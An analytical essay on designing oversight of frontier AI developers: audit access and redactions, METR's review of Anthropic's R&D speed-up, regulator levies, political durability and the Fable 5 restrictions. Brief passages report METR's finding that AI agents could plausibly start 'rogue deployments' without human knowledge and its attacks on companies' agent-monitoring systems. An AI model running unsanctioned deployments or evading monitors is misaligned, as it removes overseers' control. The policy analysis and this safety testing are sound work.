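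American courts often rule that a company gives up the right to keep legal advice secret when it shows that advice to an outside auditor. A developer might therefore refuse to show an auditor its lawyer's memo. Banks can share legal advice with their examiners without losing that right, and a law requiring audits could remove the developer's excuse by extending the same protection to advice shared with auditors.

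The Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER Act both give auditors a legal right to information. The federal bill treats ordinary compliance auditors differently from the licensed IVOs that would assess adequacy.

| | Illinois compliance audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer open? | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
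| Can it insist on on-site reading or ban notes? | Yes | Yes | Only if the restriction is reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Must the report disclose limits on access? | It must describe the auditor's methods | It must describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed | Yes, if they are material |
| Who can challenge a redaction? | No special procedure | No special procedure, though officials may write one | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general |
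| Can the public request the government's copy? | No, the law exempts unredacted reports and working papers | The audit provisions contain no specific exemption | No, the bill exempts reports and supporting materials |

The restrictions on auditors could make their conclusions hard to check. The U.S. House bill would let a developer stop a compliance auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing documents. An auditor who had compared three test runs with a summary might then have no records to show a public inspector who asked how it reached its conclusion. The bill would reduce this problem for adequacy assessments by requiring both the developer and the IVO to keep the supporting materials for at least five years.

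The bill is also stricter about redactions in an IVO's report. The developer could remove only what was reasonably necessary to protect specified interests, such as cybersecurity or trade secrets, and would have to describe and justify each removal. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could privately read the full report. A developer that published an excessively redacted report could be fined.

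Illinois has no such procedure. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, explains that the state receives the redacted report. Officials would therefore have to suspect a problem before they could challenge a redaction.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs allow security restrictions to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but do not mention public safety or national security. A developer might therefore struggle to justify extra precautions for biological weapons test results that had no commercial value. Congress could easily add public safety and national security as grounds for restrictions.

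### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research on its next models. Such help could lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

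The reviewers saw much more than a typical model tester does. METR's list of the evidence includes data on how Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used at each stage, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

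Part of the evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

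A sceptical reader could therefore accept the public data and still conclude that progress had hardly accelerated. METR had further evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing what was secret.

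Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but it is also about safety, since helping rivals move faster could leave everyone less time to build safeguards. It would be a poor reason to withhold the evidence from a government examiner, who does not build models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes a second expert's reading more valuable, but neither the public nor other researchers can see that evidence.

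### A public report and its private version

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

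The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low in mid-July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

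A private reviewer can therefore find and publish an important difference between public and private accounts without any legal power. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year.

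But Anthropic chose to give that access, and another developer could refuse. Anthropic also kept the right to redact non-public information. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to similar evidence, and would send its full findings to the government and the developer at the same time.

### What a government tester saw before release

Private testers can see information that government testers do not. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model while the company was withholding it from the public, but developers do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their best models. METR, a private organisation, saw some of that information at Anthropic.

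This case suggests that a government without the power to demand internal records may learn less than a non-profit that a developer trusts. The comparison between public and private reviewers is not direct, because the institute and METR were doing different work. The EU's AI Office does have the power to demand records, including training information that a developer would rather keep to itself.

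### Every extra reader is a target

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because secrets they share with a reviewer could leak or be stolen. Attackers have already targeted METR. According to METR (2026), someone stole a digital key in March 2026 and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

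Governments can be hacked too, and a breach can make companies more reluctant to share information with them. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told Congress that hackers had gained access to officials' emails, which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. News outlets then reported that some large banks had temporarily limited what they sent the agency electronically.

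The best approach is to bring reviewers to the information instead of sending it to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR reviewers workspace and company equipment. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see certain material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents too sensitive to share. An auditor would need a way to check those summaries, especially if the developer's own model wrote them.

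Giving six reviewers access adds little risk at a company where hundreds of employees already have it, provided the reviewers follow the same security rules. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their systems. The risk grows if a regulator or large audit firm collects every developer's secrets in one place, because a single break-in could then expose the whole industry. Having reviewers read the material at each company's offices avoids this risk but makes companies harder to compare.

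### Who can compare developers

METR came close to comparing developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

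The report does not help the public learn which company was safest. METR tried not to invite comparisons, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main conclusion. Any company could also have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, without the public finding out. METR says it made some of these choices because it needs good relationships with developers. It stands by its conclusions but does not think the pilot provided robust accountability.

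METR's tests of companies' defences would allow a more precise comparison. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff attacked internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had worked on both could tell whether one company's defences were unusually weak, though confidentiality might prevent the reviewer from using what they learned at one company to advise the other.

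State examiners can make better use of such knowledge. They could ask every developer how it decides which test runs to report, discover that only the invented company lets its head of safety discard a result without anyone else's approval, and order it to change this without naming the other companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could make similar comparisons from the IVOs' reports and order further assessments, as long as the IVOs used compatible methods. Illinois officials will find this harder because each developer chooses its own auditor and sends the state a redacted report.

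### What the public can learn

Private audits currently give the public more information than bank-style supervision would. Illinois residents will get a redacted report on each large developer, and METR published its estimate for Anthropic with a description of what was missing. Bank customers normally learn of their bank's problems only when regulators take formal action. The difference comes from disclosure rules rather than from who employs the reviewer, and legislators could require AI examiners to publish their findings as nuclear inspectors do.

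Published findings may not be enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for the public to rely on experts' private judgement. Companies and auditors have no settled methods, and researchers need to see the evidence to develop better ones. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The redactions at Anthropic, for example, prevent other researchers from testing METR's reading of the strongest evidence.

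Full publication would reveal secrets to competitors and attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both risks as reasons for withholding information, and mentions details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive. A regulator could treat the two risks differently, permanently protecting instructions for defeating a safeguard but releasing training figures once they had lost their commercial value.

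Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. They could then examine the missing evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it secure. Brundage and colleagues recommend a more routine arrangement, in which the public gets a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases its regulator, gets the full one. A regulator with the full version of the August risk report could have asked about the threshold immediately instead of waiting for METR's review in November.

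## Who pays for oversight

Frontier developers would pay most of the cost of oversight under most designs, and the largest can easily afford it. How the reviewer is paid matters more than the amount. A developer may negotiate a fee with an auditor it has chosen, pay a levy set by law, or contribute only through general taxes.

Suppose reviewers report that the invented company's virus test score is missing. If the company chose and paid them, it can replace them next year, which tends to make reviewers more lenient. If it funds them through a levy, it owes the money whatever they report. If taxpayers fund them, the company has no payment to withhold, but it can lobby the legislators who set the oversight budget.

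### How existing levies work

| Who pays | What determines each share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US national banks | The bank's assets, with a surcharge for a poor rating | Varies by bank; rates will fall by 25 per cent in 2027 |
| US nuclear plants | An equal share of reactor oversight costs, plus hourly fees for specific work | $5.554 million per reactor in fiscal 2026, plus $337 an hour |
| US drug companies | The number of applications and of drugs on sale | About $4.7 million per application with clinical data and $442,000 a year per drug in fiscal 2026 |
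| Very large online platforms in the EU | The number of EU users, up to 0.05 per cent of worldwide profit | About €45 million in total in the first year |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, receives no money from Congress. The U.S. Treasury reports that about 94 per cent of its funding comes from assessments on banks and the rest from investments and other income. Twice a year the OCC applies a scale of rates to each bank's reported assets and takes the payment from the bank's account.

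Banks in poor condition pay higher fees because they need closer supervision. Examiners rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) sets a surcharge of 50 per cent for a rating of 3 and 100 per cent for a rating of 4 or 5, calculated on no more than $250 billion of assets. A bank with assets below that limit that would normally owe $2 million therefore pays $3 million if it is rated 3 and $4 million if it is rated 4 or 5. An AI regulator could likewise charge a developer more if it repeatedly failed to fix its problems.

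The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets fees under a law that requires the agency to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain taxpayer-funded activities, from the companies it regulates. The NRC must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget. It expects to collect $188.2 million by billing companies for specific work, such as inspections and licence reviews, and the rest through annual fees.

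To set the annual fee for an operating reactor, the NRC starts with its $682.4 million budget for those reactors. It subtracts the $158.6 million it expects to bill them for specific work, adds $3.8 million for shared costs and billing adjustments, and divides the result by 95 reactors:

($682.4 million − $158.6 million + $3.8 million) ÷ 95 = $5.554 million

Each reactor also pays $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning. Congress has capped the main annual fee, as far as practicable, at its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, currently $6.537 million. Taxpayers also subsidise applicants for advanced reactors, who pay $154 an hour for certain work instead of $337. Congress could similarly use public money to keep an AI levy from burdening smaller developers.

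Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, when Congress wanted faster reviews of new medicines. The FDA uses a formula in the law to calculate its target for fee revenue, and raises about a fifth of that from applications and the rest from annual fees on drugs already on sale. Fees now fund about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The FDA may collect them only if government spending on drug reviews stays above a set minimum, which stops Congress from replacing all the public money with fees.

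### The European levy and the 2025 ruling

The European Commission charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It divides its estimated costs among them by number of users, but caps each fee at a share of the company's profit from the year before, so a platform that made no profit pays nothing. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay too much. The cap would suit AI even less well, because a developer can spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model before it makes any profit.

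Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and the EU's General Court annulled the bills on 10 September 2025. The court accepted that the Commission could charge a levy but found that it had wrongly set out its method of counting users in the decisions billing individual companies. It should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure.

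### What AI developers would pay

New York could face a similar dispute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering it, but does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the state's AI office cost $4 million a year and oversaw two developers, with revenues of $1 billion and $19 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each, while shares proportional to revenue would be $200,000 and $3.8 million.

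The Department of Financial Services could settle the formula through its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad, and would be wise to do so before sending the first bills. From 1 January 2027, a large developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would impose a much narrower fee. Large developers would pay only the cost of administering their registration, which mainly involves collecting ownership and contact details and publishing a list of developers. The fee would not cover licensing IVOs, reading their reports or preparing emergency orders. Developers would also have to hire private reviewers, which would guarantee those reviewers a market, but the officials overseeing them would depend on Congress for funding.

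The June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it charge IVOs and large developers fees up to the cost of its work. CAISI could have spent the fees without further approval from Congress, but the $100 million would still have needed a spending bill. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, one House supporter describes seeking extra money for CAISI through the 2027 spending process.

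Thomas would fund his self-regulatory organization through a levy on companies that provide computing power, set as a percentage of what their customers spend on it. If customers spent $200 billion a year, a rate of 0.05 per cent would raise $100 million. The law would set a minimum and maximum percentage to prevent underfunding and unchecked growth. Thomas expects providers to pass the cost on to everyone who uses their computers, including people running foreign or freely downloadable models in the United States.

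This would spread the cost more widely than a charge on five developers, but it would make a hospital that rents computers for ordinary AI work help pay for frontier oversight. Some developers run models in their own data centres, so the law would need a way to value computing that nobody sells. Setting the limits as percentages would let the organisation's income grow as fast as spending on computing, even if its workload did not.

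### A budget for five developers

Government examination of the leading developers might cost about $100 million a year:

5 developers × 20 examiners × $1 million = $100 million

All three inputs are assumptions. Five is the low end of an earlier estimate of the number of American frontier developers, and 20 is close to the average number of staff the New York Fed assigned to each of its largest banks. The $1 million is Thomas's benchmark for an AI engineer's annual pay. Many examiners would earn less, but the calculation leaves out the cost of offices, computers and support staff.

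The NRC's accounts give a rough idea of those extra costs. Dividing the costs behind its standard hourly rate by the number of staff who do the regulatory work gives about $500,000 per person. Of this, about $230,000 is pay and benefits and $270,000 is support and overheads. The table shows how the total changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Five developers, 20 examiners each, $1 million per examiner | $100 million |
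| The same number of examiners at the NRC's average cost | $50 million |
| Pay of $1 million each, plus the NRC's average support costs | $127 million |
| Ten developers, with 20 examiners each at $1 million | $200 million |

The first figure equals the annual sum in the June draft and is ten times the maximum that Congress provided for CAISI in 2026. But the draft listed 27 duties for CAISI, including setting guidelines, testing foreign models and licensing IVOs, so CAISI could not have spent the whole sum on examiners.

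The FRONTIER Act's AI spending threshold for a "very large" developer works out at about $3.3 billion a year, so a $20 million levy would be at most 0.6 per cent of such a company's annual AI spending. For a developer at the bill's lower threshold of $1 billion over three years, it would be 6 per cent of annual spending. A levy based on spending would therefore be fairer than charging every developer the same amount.

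### Whether levies make regulators dependent

Critics argue that levies, too, can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. Some of the best evidence comes from the FDA. In return for fees, the agency agreed to deadlines for reviewing drugs, and it negotiates new performance goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. The FDA has a strong reason to reach an agreement, because without renewal it would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers.

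The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies later withdrew 3.10 per cent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 for safety reasons, and 3.47 per cent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. That small difference is weak evidence that fees made approvals less safe, and faster approvals gave patients earlier access to useful medicines.

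The deadlines may have done more harm. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were more than five times as high, although the estimate was imprecise because withdrawals were rare. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that, once these were corrected, the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter and his colleagues maintained that the pattern remained.

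A 2021 study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug regulators in several countries similarly rushed approvals before the end of the year and major holidays. Drugs approved in those rushes had more safety problems. This suggests that pressure to finish on time can be dangerous whoever pays the regulator. An AI levy would carry the same risk if developers secured a deadline for safety reviews in return for paying it.

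Under an executive order of May 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also tying fees to deadlines. It has set fixed caps on what it may charge for certain reviews that companies request, and it plans to set the deadlines in a later rule. The NRC expects the caps to make costs predictable and its work more efficient. But a reviewer who finds an unexpected problem when fees are near the cap may have less freedom to investigate it.

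Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, shows what can happen when one company provides a large share of a regulator's income. In the years before, its fees, called assessments, made up 12 to 15 per cent of the revenue of its main federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but the agency had done little to make it correct them. In an email, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive his "largest constituent assessment-wise". The fees were not necessarily the cause of the agency's inaction, because its deferential approach to supervision may explain much of it.

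Banks can also change supervisors by switching between federal and state charters. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* attributes its 25 per cent cut in rates to the agency's growing surplus and its wish to attract new entrants to the federal system. The OCC's *Bulletin 2025-21* (2025) had already announced rate cuts of 30 per cent on assets below $40 billion and 22 per cent on assets above that. Together, the two rounds of cuts reduce the rates on assets below $40 billion by almost half. Returning a surplus is reasonable, but an agency that wants to attract companies also has a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

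The danger would be greater if five AI developers split a regulator's $100 million budget equally. Each would provide 20 per cent, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid. The annual fee for one reactor is less than 1 per cent of what the NRC recovers. If one AI developer closed, the regulator would lose $20 million or have to raise each remaining company's bill from $20 million to $25 million. A levy based on current revenue would create another conflict, because ordering a developer to withdraw a popular model could reduce the regulator's income.

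Congress could reduce this dependence by basing each developer's fee on its average spending over several earlier years and letting the regulator keep a reserve. If taxpayers also provided half of the $100 million, each developer's share of the budget would fall to 10 per cent. A rule like the FDA's minimum for public spending would discourage Congress from cutting that contribution as fees rose.

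A regulator funded by a levy would still be more independent of developers than an auditor paid by its client. A developer might lobby for a lower levy or threaten to move abroad, but it could not take its money to a more lenient regulator unless Congress let it choose between regulators.

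## Which design survives a change of government

Supporters of mandated private audits can argue that the audits would outlast state supervision. A president can weaken an agency by replacing its leaders or cutting its staff, but only Congress can repeal an audit requirement it has written into law. Developers pay for the audits, so Congress does not have to fund them each year. The law also creates firms that depend on audits for revenue and will lobby to keep them.

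A hostile government can weaken mandated audits without repealing the duty. It can set weak standards or license undemanding auditors, and the reports will still arrive on time. Auditors have good reason to defend the mandate but less reason to defend its rigour, since an easy audit may earn the same fee. Congress can also override state mandates. The FRONTIER Act would override Illinois's audit mandate, perhaps before anyone has carried out an audit under it.

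Legislators can also cut either kind of oversight from a bill before it passes. In California, they removed the state division from SB 1047 and the audit requirement from SB 53.

### Who can dismiss a regulator

For about 90 years, Congress protected the heads of some federal agencies from being fired over policy. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members anyway, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

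In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being removed without cause. They reasoned that commissioners use the president's executive power when they make rules, investigate businesses and bring cases. They concluded that the president must be able to remove commissioners so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* warns that similar provisions at dozens of agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing".

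The head of a federal AI regulator would also investigate companies and enforce the law, so Congress probably could not protect that person either. On the same day, the court ruled five to four that the president needs a substantial cause to remove a Fed governor, but placing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve might not help. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* points to a footnote in which the majority declined to extend this protection to new powers "attenuated from monetary policy", which would almost certainly include AI oversight.

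The ruling makes federal supervision less stable, but not always weaker, because a president who wants stricter oversight can now install new leaders immediately. It does not affect New York's AI office or the EU's.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Congress set up the NRC in 1975 so that the officials judging the safety of reactors would not also be promoting nuclear power. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how Trump brought the agency under closer control well before the court ruled. Since February 2025, the NRC has had to send significant draft rules to the White House before publishing them, and the president settles any disagreement. Trump fired a Democratic commissioner in June 2025. Officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, joined a committee that steers the NRC's reforms. Three officials told Camacho anonymously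 that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

The Trump administration says that regulation has stifled nuclear energy for decades. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chair of the NRC in January 2026, argues that regulators must license reactors faster to meet soaring demand for power (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). But White House review has sometimes slowed the commission down. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, and the White House was still reviewing it nine months later.

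Inspectors are also doing less. Part of the 38 per cent cut in baseline inspection hours came from a 2025 instruction to check only the minimum number of samples under each procedure, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant operators will take over from the NRC in leading the drills that test plants' security, while the NRC observes.

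The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies these cuts by citing Trump's orders, as well as 25 years of safe operation and the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with support from both parties in 2024.

The ADVANCE Act also let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. ARI wants much the same powers for an AI regulator. But GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. By July 2026 it had given 18 people a total of $335,000 in bonuses and had not used the other two powers. NRC officials blamed a recent reorganisation and an unfinished review of staffing needs. A law can therefore allow a regulator to recruit experts without ensuring that its leaders will do so.

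### Bank supervision by memo

The Federal Reserve had better protection than the NRC. Its governors kept their security of tenure, and it does not depend on Congress for money. But its supervision changed quickly after Trump named Michelle Bowman vice chair for supervision in March 2025.

Bowman planned to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington from about 500 employees to 350 by the end of 2026, according to AFP's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* adds that the division would shrink through retirements and other voluntary departures. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, said the Fed had taken nearly a decade to build this capacity. A later government that wanted to rebuild it might need about as long.

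Changing what examiners look for was easier still. The division's managers sent staff a memo of new principles in October 2025 and a replacement six months later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that such changes can take effect immediately, without going through the process for making regulations. In the first memo, managers warned against paying too much attention to processes, Fortune (2025) reported. That warning would matter even more for AI. Risk governance consists largely of processes and documents, so similar instructions could remove much of an AI examiner's job without changing the law that created it.

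Bank supervision has proved very durable as an institution, however. Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s, under presidents of both parties. But a sympathetic government does not guarantee good supervision. Tarullo points out that supervisors' failings at the three large banks that collapsed in spring 2023 had continued under both Republican and Democratic appointees.

### New names for the AI institutes

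Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour won the 2024 election, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute, created under the Biden administration, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

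Neither institute had a law of its own, so ministers and officials could change its purpose with an announcement. Both kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers under their new names. The British institute then received a larger budget, while CAISI stayed small and lost several leaders. Political support seems to have mattered more than legal status, at least over these few years.

### How the audit mandate of 2002 has fared

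The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB, is the best comparison for a private audit mandate. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their companies' internal controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to report on them. The table shows how the auditor requirement has changed.

| Year | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Larger companies begin the audits | The SEC, which set the date |
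| 2007 | A less detailed auditing standard replaces the original one | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| 2010 | Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares become permanently exempt | Congress |
| 2012 | Most newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion become exempt for up to five years | Congress |
| 2020 | Companies with revenue below $100 million and less than $700 million in publicly held shares become exempt | The SEC |

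The audits have continued at large companies under presidents of both parties. Companies that disliked the cost won exemptions rather than repeal, and President Obama, a Democrat, signed both exemptions that Congress passed, so a mandate can shrink even without a hostile government. Exemptions could do more damage in AI, because raising a threshold slightly might exempt one of only five developers, though the largest would probably be the last to qualify.

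This history may also make AI audits look more durable than they would be. Investors are a powerful group, and they want reliable accounts because their own money is at stake. The four largest accounting firms employ more than a million people worldwide. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are not organised in this way, and AI evaluation organisations are tiny compared with the accounting firms.

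### The attempt to abolish the auditors' inspector

The PCAOB, which inspects these auditors, came closer to being abolished. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a Trump tax and spending bill that would have done this and given the PCAOB's duties to the SEC.

Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the PCAOB provision did not qualify, and senators dropped it. The board survived because of a rule about budget bills, not because of the accounting firms or the idea of private auditing.

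The SEC already had easier ways to change the board. In July 2025 its new chairman, Paul Atkins, had the PCAOB's chair resign, and the SEC later cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent. The SEC had also replaced the entire board in 2017, under Jay Clayton, who now leads Trump's AI task force, and dismissed its chair in 2021, after President Biden took office. Companies had to hire auditors throughout this time, but each new administration chose who would inspect those auditors.

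### The Fable 5 episode

Some opponents of state supervision fear that a government will use examiners to reward its friends and punish its critics. Examiners would know a developer's secrets and have wide discretion. But in June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without any examiners.

Anthropic had kept its stronger model, Mythos 5, from most users because of its hacking abilities, and had just released a limited version called Fable 5. On 12 June, only ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary vetting, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the directive did not specify the security concerns.

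According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the administration's request, only customers approved by the government could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 20 customers were approved. Hours later, Anthropic said that the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again. Fable stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, which *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) dates to 30 June. Thomas says that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies.

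These facts do not prove a political motive. Officials had worried about Mythos since Anthropic warned that the model was good at finding software flaws, and they also restricted OpenAI. But the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found only risks that other public models also posed. The government also released the stronger model first, though only to selected users.

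Outsiders could not tell whether the government was acting out of caution or retaliation, because there was no published standard or hearing. Representative Lori Trahan, later a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair process set out in statute.

Fable's restrictions lasted 18 days. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to ask a court for an extension by 15 June. The order would have stayed in force during a fast court review, but would have lapsed if judges had not ruled within a fixed period. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last 45 days, so one could have covered all 18 days without a judge weighing the evidence, though Anthropic could have asked for a hearing. But the Commerce Department used export controls, which the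 bill might leave available. To prevent a repeat, Congress would also have to stop officials from using other laws to bypass the new procedure.

Examiners who already knew Fable's safeguards could have told the Commerce Department whether the danger was real, but they could also have given a vindictive official something to use against the company. Suppose they discovered that both the invented company and a rival had left a bad virus test result out of a summary for managers. The official could punish only the company whose chief executive had criticised the president. If examination findings were confidential, as they are in banking, outsiders would not know that the rival had done the same. Publishing comparable findings on every developer would make this kind of favouritism easier to see.

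### Whether licensed auditors would be safer

A private auditor cannot suspend a model, so a vindictive official could do less damage through one than through a state supervisor. But the auditor may need the government's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses private auditors (IVOs), without a Senate vote. The Commerce Department also imposed the controls on Fable. An IVO that had found a model acceptable might hesitate to say so publicly while the Secretary was trying to suspend that model.

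Even so, an IVO's assessment of Fable before its release could have helped in June by giving journalists and judges an opinion from outside both Anthropic and the administration. Illinois does not license its auditors, so its officials cannot threaten to revoke a licence, but they also cannot remove a bad auditor by revoking one.

Thomas would instead have examiners answer to a self-regulatory organization's board, whose members would serve staggered terms of more than four years. He expects the supervising agency to follow the party in power, so he would make it give reasons for changing the organization's rules and would let courts settle disputes. The courts might not accept that such a board is outside the president's control. When the Supreme Court considered the PCAOB in 2010, both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although the law describes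 it as a private body. An AI board that chose its own members would have a better claim to be private, but it would still enforce binding rules under federal law.

Oversight by several governments is also harder for one new administration to undo. A new president acting alone cannot dismiss the staff of New York's AI office or cancel the Illinois audits. If Congress replaced both with a single federal system, one administration could weaken all of that oversight.

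### How much the cases can support

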